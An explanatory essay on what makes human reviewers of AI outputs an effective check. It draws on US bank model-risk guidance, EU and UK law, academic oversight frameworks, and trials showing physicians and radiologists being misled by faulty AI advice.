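# Human reviewers who can overrule AI outputs: independence, standing and expertise

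## What is effective challenge, and how does a bank's validation function provide it?

Effective challenge is the central idea in US supervisors' guidance on how banks should control the risks of their quantitative models. It means critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can get the model changed. Supervisors issued the guidance in 2011, with loan scoring, securities valuation and loss estimates in mind, and rewrote it in April 2026. Hospitals, insurers and online platforms now use AI systems that propose a diagnosis, a refusal of coverage or the removal of a post, and many laws and company policies allow this on condition that a person can overrule the system. Whether that person is a real check depends on much the same conditions that bank supervisors have tried to specify since 2011.

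The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote the original text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its file numbers, SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12. The OCC supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

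### The basic vocabulary

Under the 2011 definition, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A navigation app, for example, takes in maps and traffic speeds, computes how long each route will take and displays an arrival time.

Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on incorrect or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC traced it to two main causes. A model may contain errors, as when a navigation app's map still includes a bridge that closed last month. People may also misuse a sound model. For example, a lorry driver might follow an app that plans routes for cars and arrive at a tunnel too low for the lorry. More accurate calculations would not prevent this kind of misuse, so the regulators wanted banks to control how staff use models as well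 as how they build them.

Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected, and the testers should have no stake in the result. For example, a motoring magazine might log several thousand journeys and compare a navigation app's predicted arrival times with the real ones. The magazine's tester is a validator, a person who tests a model as a whole.

A reviewer, by contrast, decides whether a single output stands, as a driver does when the app suggests a left turn and she decides whether to take it. If she drives straight on, she has overridden the app. An override is a decision to reject or change an output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, as when the driver passes a "road closed" sign because the screen still shows a clear route. The magazine knows how often the app errs and the driver doesn't, but only she can see the water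 on the road ahead. Bank supervisors wrote mainly about the kind of work the magazine does.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The 2011 text rests on the premise that every model simplifies reality and so will be wrong somewhere. Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, said in the OCC's announcement that banks should treat model risk like other risks, by identifying its sources, assessing its size and taking steps to control it. The guiding principle for managing model risk was effective challenge, which the regulators defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. They wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

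Incentives determine whether a challenger wants to find faults. The regulators say these incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from the people who develop the model, and when pay and corporate culture support criticism. Banks can tie validators' compensation and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their work is. An analyst whose bonus grows with the number of models that launch on schedule has an incentive to overlook faults. Banks can also build a supportive culture by encouraging people to question decisions. The regulators put less trust in challenge from the model's own users, who seldom dispute a result that favours them.

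To be competent, validators need the modelling skill to follow a complex method, and they need to know the line of business and what the bank intends to do with the model. A statistician who has never seen a mortgage file may check every equation and miss that brokers, who earn a commission on each loan, type in the applicant's income. The model's developer can explain a great deal to the validator, but the regulators warned banks not to treat the developer as an objective or sole source of information.

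Validators need influence for their findings to lead to changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC said this influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation, and commitment from higher management. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings up the hierarchy. Their manager should have enough rank to get problems fixed in good time, and risk-control staff should be able to restrict a model's use. If validators find significant deficiencies before a model's first use, the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. This default puts the burden on the developer to answer the validators' objections before launch.

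Strength in one of these qualities does little to make up for a lack of another. For example, if a validator is skilled and candid but has no authority, nobody has to respond to their memos.

### Why independence is "not an end in itself"

The regulators wanted "a degree of independence" between the people who build models and the people who test them, but did not demand strict separation. Validation should generally be done by people with no responsibility for developing or using the model. Independence is "not an end in itself"; its purpose is to align the validators' incentives with the goals of validation. Separate reporting lines may support it, but the regulators judge independence by actions and outcomes, because a bank may have other ways to prevent bias.

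The regulators had partly practical reasons for not requiring complete separation between validators and a model's developers and users. Developers and users often know the model best, and the regulators accepted that they may do some validation work most effectively, provided that an independent party reviews that work critically and carries out further checks. Complete separation would exclude this knowledge from validation. A bank could also comply with a separation rule by moving its validators into another department while continuing to ignore their reports.

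The evidence that counts is therefore conduct: how full and clear the documentation is, which issues objective parties raised, and what management did about them. As evidence of influence, the regulators pointed to "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation. Such changes are better evidence than a validator's title because they show that she could change something in practice, presumably even when the developer wanted to finish and the business unit wanted to start selling.

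A record of model changes is an imperfect test of influence. A bank may have few changes to show because its models are already good, or it may fill the record with trivial repairs to bad ones. The regulators wrote only that influence "may be demonstrated" in this way. Examiners can learn most from the record by comparing it with the problems that validators raised, because many serious findings and no changes strongly suggest that the validators lack influence.

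Under the 2011 text, internal audit evaluates the objectivity, competence and organisational standing of the main validation staff without repeating their work. Auditors who have done some of the validation themselves do not take part in assessing the overall framework.

### The three elements of validation, applied to a credit score

Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates the probability that a new credit-card customer will default within two years. The example is invented, but the steps follow the 2011 guidance. Validation has three core elements.

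Before the bank uses the model, the validator begins evaluating its conceptual soundness, which means checking whether the design makes sense. She reads the developers' documentation and asks why they chose these variables and this method over the alternatives. She checks whether the data represent the people the bank will score. If the developers used records of long-standing customers and the bank plans to market the card to students, the model's estimates for students may be unreliable. She then runs a sensitivity analysis by changing the inputs slightly and watching the output. If a 1 percent rise in stated income moves the estimated probability from 4 to 9 percent, the model is probably unstable. She also tests extreme values to find where the model stops working.

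Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes live. One part is process verification, which checks that every component still functions as designed. For example, a software update might put monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, making every applicant's income look too low. Another part is benchmarking, in which the validator compares the model's inputs and outputs with other data or models. For credit risk, the regulators suggested vendors' models and data from retail credit bureaus. A discrepancy is a reason to investigate but does not prove the model wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. The models may also agree because they share a mistake. The 2011 text also makes the analysis of overrides part of monitoring.

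Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that played no part in the model's development and a time span that matches the forecast. Say the model gave 10,000 new customers an average default probability of 4 percent. It then predicts about 400 defaults. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be at most the square root of 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 20, so the count should fall between roughly 360 and 440 in nineteen cases out of twenty. A count of 520 is far outside that range. The validator must then find out whether the model lacks an important factor, has some other flaw in its specification, or met with chance. (Defaults are not really independent, because a recession pushes many people under at once, so a careful validator would allow a wider range.)

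She would also check rank order, meaning whether customers with worse scores defaulted more often than those with better ones. If the ranking is right but the model predicts too few defaults overall, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking is wrong, that suggests the bank should rebuild the model. The regulators recommended testing any adjusted version and the original against the same outcomes. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

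Because the full back-test takes two years to produce a result, the regulators recommended supplementing it with early-warning measures. In this example, one such measure could be the share of customers who miss a payment in their first three months. Even after two years, the bank will never learn how the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the purpose of back-testing is to "test the model, not individual forecast values". If a model gives a customer a 4 percent probability of default, neither a default nor a repayment shows that the model was wrong. An error in its probabilities is visible only across thousands of cases, so a validator with that data can detect it, but a person reviewing one application cannot.

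### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 text with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), numbered SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The revision keeps effective challenge but rewords it as critical analysis by "objective experts" who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes, from a model's development through to its monitoring. These experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to get changes made. "Expertise" replaces the earlier term "competence", "standing" is added to "influence", and the earlier heading of "incentives" is narrowed to independence.

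Independence, expertise and standing can also describe a person who reviews AI outputs. An independent reviewer has no pay, targets or reporting lines that reward agreeing with the AI. An expert reviewer knows enough to judge the case without the AI and knows where the AI fails. A reviewer with standing has the authority and rank to make an override take effect, and is protected from being penalized for it.

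Much of the supporting detail has gone, as a comparison of the two texts shows.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates, even from expert judgment | Complex methods only; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
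| Elements of validation | Conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, with detailed procedures | The same three, in general terms |
| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | Timing varies with the model and its use |
| First use before validation | Possible where data are lacking, with compensating controls | Possible also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
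| Validators' pay | Banks can tie it to the quality of critical review | No passage |
| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge and escalate | Standing and influence, without further detail |
| Evidence of influence | A record of models that changed | No passage |

The law firm Orrick concluded in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies had de-emphasised the independence of validation. It pointed to a sentence in the new guidance that makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Taken alone, that sentence is close to the 2011 position, which treated independence as a means and judged validation by its outcomes. The larger change is that the new guidance largely leaves banks to decide which arrangements tend to produce candid criticism and what evidence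 would show that it had worked, both of which the 2011 guidance described. The new guidance does still mention misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest that needs clear accountability.

The new guidance also has less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets; Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. It is also relevant to smaller banks if their models are unusually prevalent or complex, or if they do business outside traditional community banking. The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor control of model risk. Orrick attributes the loosening to complaints that the old guidance had become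 more prescriptive than its drafters intended, especially at community banks.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a machine-learning credit score but not to a language model that summarises the applicant's file for a loan officer. For generative and agentic systems, the agencies refer banks to their general risk-management and governance practices.

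In April the OCC also announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information, which gathers comments and imposes no rules, on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still a plan on 12 June, when CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were already asking banks about guardrails and human oversight of AI. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the agencies had issued it. The FDIC did ask for comments on a different programme, its information-technology examinations, and FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* notes that agentic AI comes up in that request.

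The OCC filled part of the gap on its own. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic systems. The title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC disclosed that it had prepared the document with the help of such a system and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content. The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework treats the principles of model risk management as possibly instructive for these systems and allows banks to adapt the independence of the work to the use.

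It also applies to people who review individual outputs, whom the model guidance mostly does not address. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. For uses with serious consequences, examiners may consider whether these people have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

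## What changes when a person reviews single AI outputs instead of the model?

Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, a bank should reject a model if validation finds faults too severe to repair. A person who reviews single outputs can reject only the output under review, and the rejection doesn't change how the model handles the next case.

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to assess whether care is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. The system proposes 10,000 refusals a year (all figures here are invented), and 20 doctors review 500 each. It underestimates how long people who live alone need to stay in a rehabilitation unit after a hip operation, which causes 200 wrong refusals a year. Each doctor sees about ten of these, or one every five weeks, scattered among 490 other cases. If the doctors catch half, the other 100 patients are still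 refused care, and the same thing happens the following year.

A validator who compared the system's estimates with past patients' recovery times could find the pattern. The insurer could then stop using the system for people who live alone until the developers fixed it.

A doctor's standing covers only her own cases. Her overrides can still help expose the fault, but only if somebody collects all the reviewers' overrides and looks for patterns. In 2011 the regulators asked banks to do this, examining the reasons for overrides and tracking how well the overrides performed. They regarded an override as a sign that the model had limitations or was not working as intended. They said that if overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the model often needed revision. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides.

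*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar connection in its general framework for human oversight. It separates real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where people monitor the system's performance over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A further layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. A committee can limit the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. One person may hold several of these roles, but being able to correct a report does not by itself allow the radiologist to suspend the system.

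### The reviewer as a model user

In the bank scheme, the people who override outputs are the model's users. For example, a loan officer might lend to an applicant despite a poor score. The regulators valued users' questions because users know the business and want models that work, but they did not want banks to depend on those questions. Their reasons closely fit the case of an insurer's reviewer.

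The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that users may challenge a model only weakly if it barely affects their own results, if changing it would seem to hurt the business line, or if change looks expensive or difficult. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's proposal to refuse a $14,000 stay in a rehabilitation unit. Her salary is the same whether the system is right or wrong. Approving the stay costs her employer $14,000. It also takes her more time if she can accept a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it. She has reasons to let the refusal stand even if nobody has asked her to save money.

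Users also tend to focus on whatever most affects their measured performance or pay. If the insurer measures the doctor's turnaround time, she will complain when the system sends her incomplete files, because they slow her down. She has less reason to ask whether its estimates suit people who live alone.

The regulators said that users seldom contest results that favour them, and warned that users may think a model carries little risk simply because its results look favourable to the institution. A bank discovers many of its bad loans when the borrowers stop paying, but an insurer records a wrong refusal of care as a saving, and will probably keep that saving unless the patient or the treating doctor appeals.

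Reviewers who catch one kind of error more often than another can introduce a bias that the AI did not have. Suppose the system decides 1,000 requests, wrongly approving 40 and wrongly refusing 40. Managers look hard for needless spending, so reviewers overturn 32 of the wrong approvals but only 8 of the wrong refusals. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they override, is 50 percent. That leaves 8 wrong approvals and 32 wrong refusals, so patients now suffer four errors for every one that the insurer suffers, compared with one for one under the AI alone. An insurer that reported only the overall catch rate would hide this imbalance.

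The analogy is limited because a doctor has professional duties that a loan officer does not, and appeals, lawsuits and fines can make a wrong refusal expensive. Some US states also regulate who may refuse care. The regulators based their judgment on supervisory experience, worded it with "may" and "tend", and cited no experiments. It is still a good reason to check which decisions a reviewer's incentives favor before counting her as a safeguard.

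In the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and OCC still encourage users to ask questions and call "constructive engagement" a way to improve models. But they dropped the passage warning banks why challenges from users may fail.

### What general laws ask of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the reviewer in the most detail. Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment, education and the courts, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

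Article 14 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent can be disputed in each case. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

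These duties do not apply yet. The compliance consultant Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

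Once the duties apply, a company will not be able to avoid them by adding a reviewer. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reads this as ruling out any exemption for a human in the loop. Bauer paraphrases it more narrowly, saying that adding a person does not change the classification if that person cannot in fact overturn the output, but the quoted words contain no such condition.

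The wording of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) could still change, because the draft went out for comment before a final version. The guidelines concern which systems count as high-risk, and contain less on what makes a good reviewer. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines, planned for 2026, on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Those would be the natural place to explain Articles 14 and 26.

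The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

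In 2018 Europe's data-protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, finalised guidelines describing the human who intervenes, whom Article 22 leaves undefined. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count as involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

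Employing a reviewer doesn't change a company's duties under the EU's AI Act, but under the GDPR, Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision if a reviewer takes a meaningful part in it. This gives companies a motive to call their reviewers' work meaningful, and the person affected will seldom be able to check whether it is.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit significant automated decisions in more circumstances. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions, which matter to hospitals and insurers, remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers may make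 regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act contains little about the reviewer's qualifications or position.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, had been more specific in its 2020 guidance on AI, written under the earlier rules. It wanted organisations to train reviewers to anticipate when a system might be wrong. It also wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and to be confident that they could do so without being penalised. The ICO thought this also required a supportive culture. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

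| Rule | Expertise | Standing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, knowledge of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias | Authority, support, ability to override or stop the system; no express protection from penalties | No requirement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No requirement | A right to human intervention, with no description of the reviewer's authority | No requirement |
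| EU regulators' reading of Article 22 | Competence to change the decision; use of all relevant data | Authority to change the decision | No requirement |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No express requirement | Involvement must be meaningful; a right to human intervention | No requirement |
| ICO guidance of 2020 | Training on how and when the system fails | Authority to override, without fear of a penalty | Supportive culture, but no rule on pay, targets or reporting lines |

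None of these rules requires independence. An insurer could give a doctor excellent training and full authority to reverse refusals, then pay her a bonus for reversing few of them. Nothing in the wording of Article 26 forbids the bonus. A regulator might argue that it undermines her authority or makes her involvement less than meaningful, but would have to rely on general wording because the legislators wrote no rule about such bonuses. Even for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match, the AI Act requires only that they have competence, training and authority.

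The same legislators required independence for those who examine a whole system or organisation, as a bank's validator examines a whole model, but not for a person who reviews single decisions. The AI Act requires notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale, to be independent of the provider. The GDPR bars an organisation from telling its data protection officer how to do the job, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it.

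### What researchers add to the three conditions

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that.

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores her by default.
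- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three also make her morally responsible for what happens, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer for an error if it gave her no real power to prevent it.

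Causal power is close to standing, and epistemic access is close to expertise, although it also covers the information the reviewer has in front of her. Self-control has no clear counterpart in the bank guidance. A validator may spend weeks on one model, so a brief lapse in attention matters little, but a reviewer with dozens of files to clear by the evening may miss an error entirely if her attention lapses.

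Requiring reviewers to have fitting intentions serves part of the purpose that independence served for bank supervisors, but an outsider can check a bonus scheme more easily than an intention. The scheme also doesn't determine the intention, since a conscientious doctor may resist a bad bonus scheme and a doctor with no bonus may not care about reviewing well. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act contains little that directly requires fitting intentions, because it regulates actions rather than motives. They note that its penalties are a strong incentive to comply, but a company can comply with Article 26 and still reward agreement with the AI.

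Their most useful examples concern conflicts within one job. A personnel manager may have to monitor a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, she has to fail at one of her tasks. An insurer's reviewer is in a similar position if she must protect patients from wrong refusals and also keep spending within a target. Accountability can also backfire. If reviewers must file a report after every override, they may accept outputs they doubt because they fear they could not justify the change.

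Better software may not remove such conflicts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that a motivating and satisfying job could make overseers more likely to have appropriate intentions. That might help a bored reviewer, but it would not change what the insurer pays her for.

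The four conditions also don't specify how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately chose words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of oversight. The account therefore applies widely, but an insurer could claim that its own costs are among the "other interests" that a reviewer should give suitable weight, and a court would still have to decide how much weight is suitable.

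Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This focus on results is closer to how bank supervisors judge independence, by actions and outcomes. They say monitoring requires that the right information be available and that the overseer be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, which they define as tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. The action must also be feasible given its cost, the effort involved and the time left. They discuss incentives later, among the unsolved problems, and warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

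The group also produced a template for describing who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is useful to learn before launch, but the exercise did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. The framework and the 2024 paper share two authors, Langer and Baum, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker support than it would be from separate groups.

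### Green's objection, and what can be said against it

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, doubts that policies of this kind protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. Second, because the policies are written as if they can, officials gain false confidence, and faulty or controversial algorithms gain legitimacy. Vendors and agencies can then escape accountability for any harm, since a person was supposedly in charge.

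Green also sees practical problems with human oversight of commercial systems. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments to the Financial Times on the algorithm behind Gmail's spam protection. He said that overseers have many cases and little time, and that people may judge account bans poorly anyway.

The GDPR shows how legitimation could work in law. If an organisation persuades a regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, its decisions fall outside Article 22, even if those reviewers miss most of the errors. Under the Commission's draft reading of the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person reviews its outputs. Green's argument is therefore stronger against the GDPR rule than against the AI Act.

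Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence presented by critics such as Green but reject the conclusion that human oversight has no value. They describe the research as mixed and point to cases in which operators identified a system's errors. They also cite a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The machine decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Limiting the person's choice to this set made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

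That last example supports combining people and machines more than it supports overrides. The person does better partly because she cannot choose an answer outside the set, and nobody reviews the cases that the machine decides alone. The operators who caught errors are better evidence against Green's first claim, since they show that reviewers can sometimes do the job, though not that an ordinary reviewer with a full queue will.

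Whether the oversight rule helps or harms people also depends on what would happen without it. If an agency would abandon a faulty algorithm unless it could point to a human reviewer, the rule does harm by keeping the algorithm in use. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches one wrong decision in five helps some people. Green's legitimation argument depends on the first situation being common, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have dropped without the rule.

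Under his alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm in that decision and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A private insurer has no obvious equivalent to that approval, but it could test its reviewers before relying on them, much as a bank tests a model before its first use. For instance, it could give them old cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

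## What lets a reviewer notice that the AI is wrong?

Researchers have tested physicians by putting errors into AI advice and scoring the resulting diagnoses. A reviewer can notice an error only if something she knows conflicts with the output. She may have reached her own answer, or read a fact in the file that the AI missed. She then has to take the conflict seriously rather than explain it away. Gaube and colleagues list the detectability of an error separately from the reviewer's ability to find it. A made-up blood test is easy to catch by checking the file, but a plausible wrong diagnosis based on correct facts is hard to catch that way.

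### Physicians who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases each. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ordinary reference sources and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, could see the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

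In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored an average of 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those with flawed advice.

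Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the gap is between physicians who got good advice and physicians who got bad advice. Part of the gap exists because the second group missed out on helpful advice, and only part because bad advice spoiled answers they would have got right alone. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it. But even with 20 hours of training and about twelve minutes per case, physicians did markedly worse when the advice was wrong.

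The researchers in that trial wrote the errors themselves, whereas Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI made. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations. For this experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first recorded an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

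Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, a physician started with the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of those 48 cases, or 65 percent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The physicians with the catch rate of 23 out of 25 were also sceptical of good advice. In 50 other decisions, the physician had started with a wrong answer, CORA was right, and no citation seemed to support CORA's answer. The physicians rejected the correct answer in 33 of those decisions. An organisation that looked only at the catch rate would miss these false overrides, or rejections of correct outputs.

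The 48 cases also leave out errors that the physicians were badly placed to catch. An independent judgment is a poor safeguard if it is wrong on the same questions as the AI, and the published counts imply 44 further decisions in which the physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer. None of the 44 ended with the right answer. Across all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physicians finished with the correct answer in 31, about a third.

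These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise and observational. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated the citations generously. To test whether the citations persuaded physicians or being persuaded raised their ratings, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the citations.

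Cardiologists did better in a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical system that Google built on a language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented content, in 6.5 percent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified the hallucinations, and that cardiologists and the system together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent figure comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it can't include hallucinations they missed. The examples are also errors that a reviewer can find by checking the patient's file. In one, the system described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly mention. The cardiologists often called such errors mild.

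### How much experience helps

Radiologists had shown the same weakness before language models reached hospitals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 of them read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

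| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a mostly accurate system could easily conclude that junior radiologists catch its errors as well as senior ones do.

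The experiment is weak evidence of how often radiologists miss errors in a working clinic. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should tolerate in a product. Such frequent errors might make the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where weeks may pass between errors. But they could not check the simulated product's record or learn how it tends to behave, as they might with a real one.

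Other research finds effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and people outside the specialty agree with wrong outputs more often, and that users defer more when an output is harder to verify. Expertise probably helps partly by making verification easier, because a specialist can see at a glance what a junior would have to look up.

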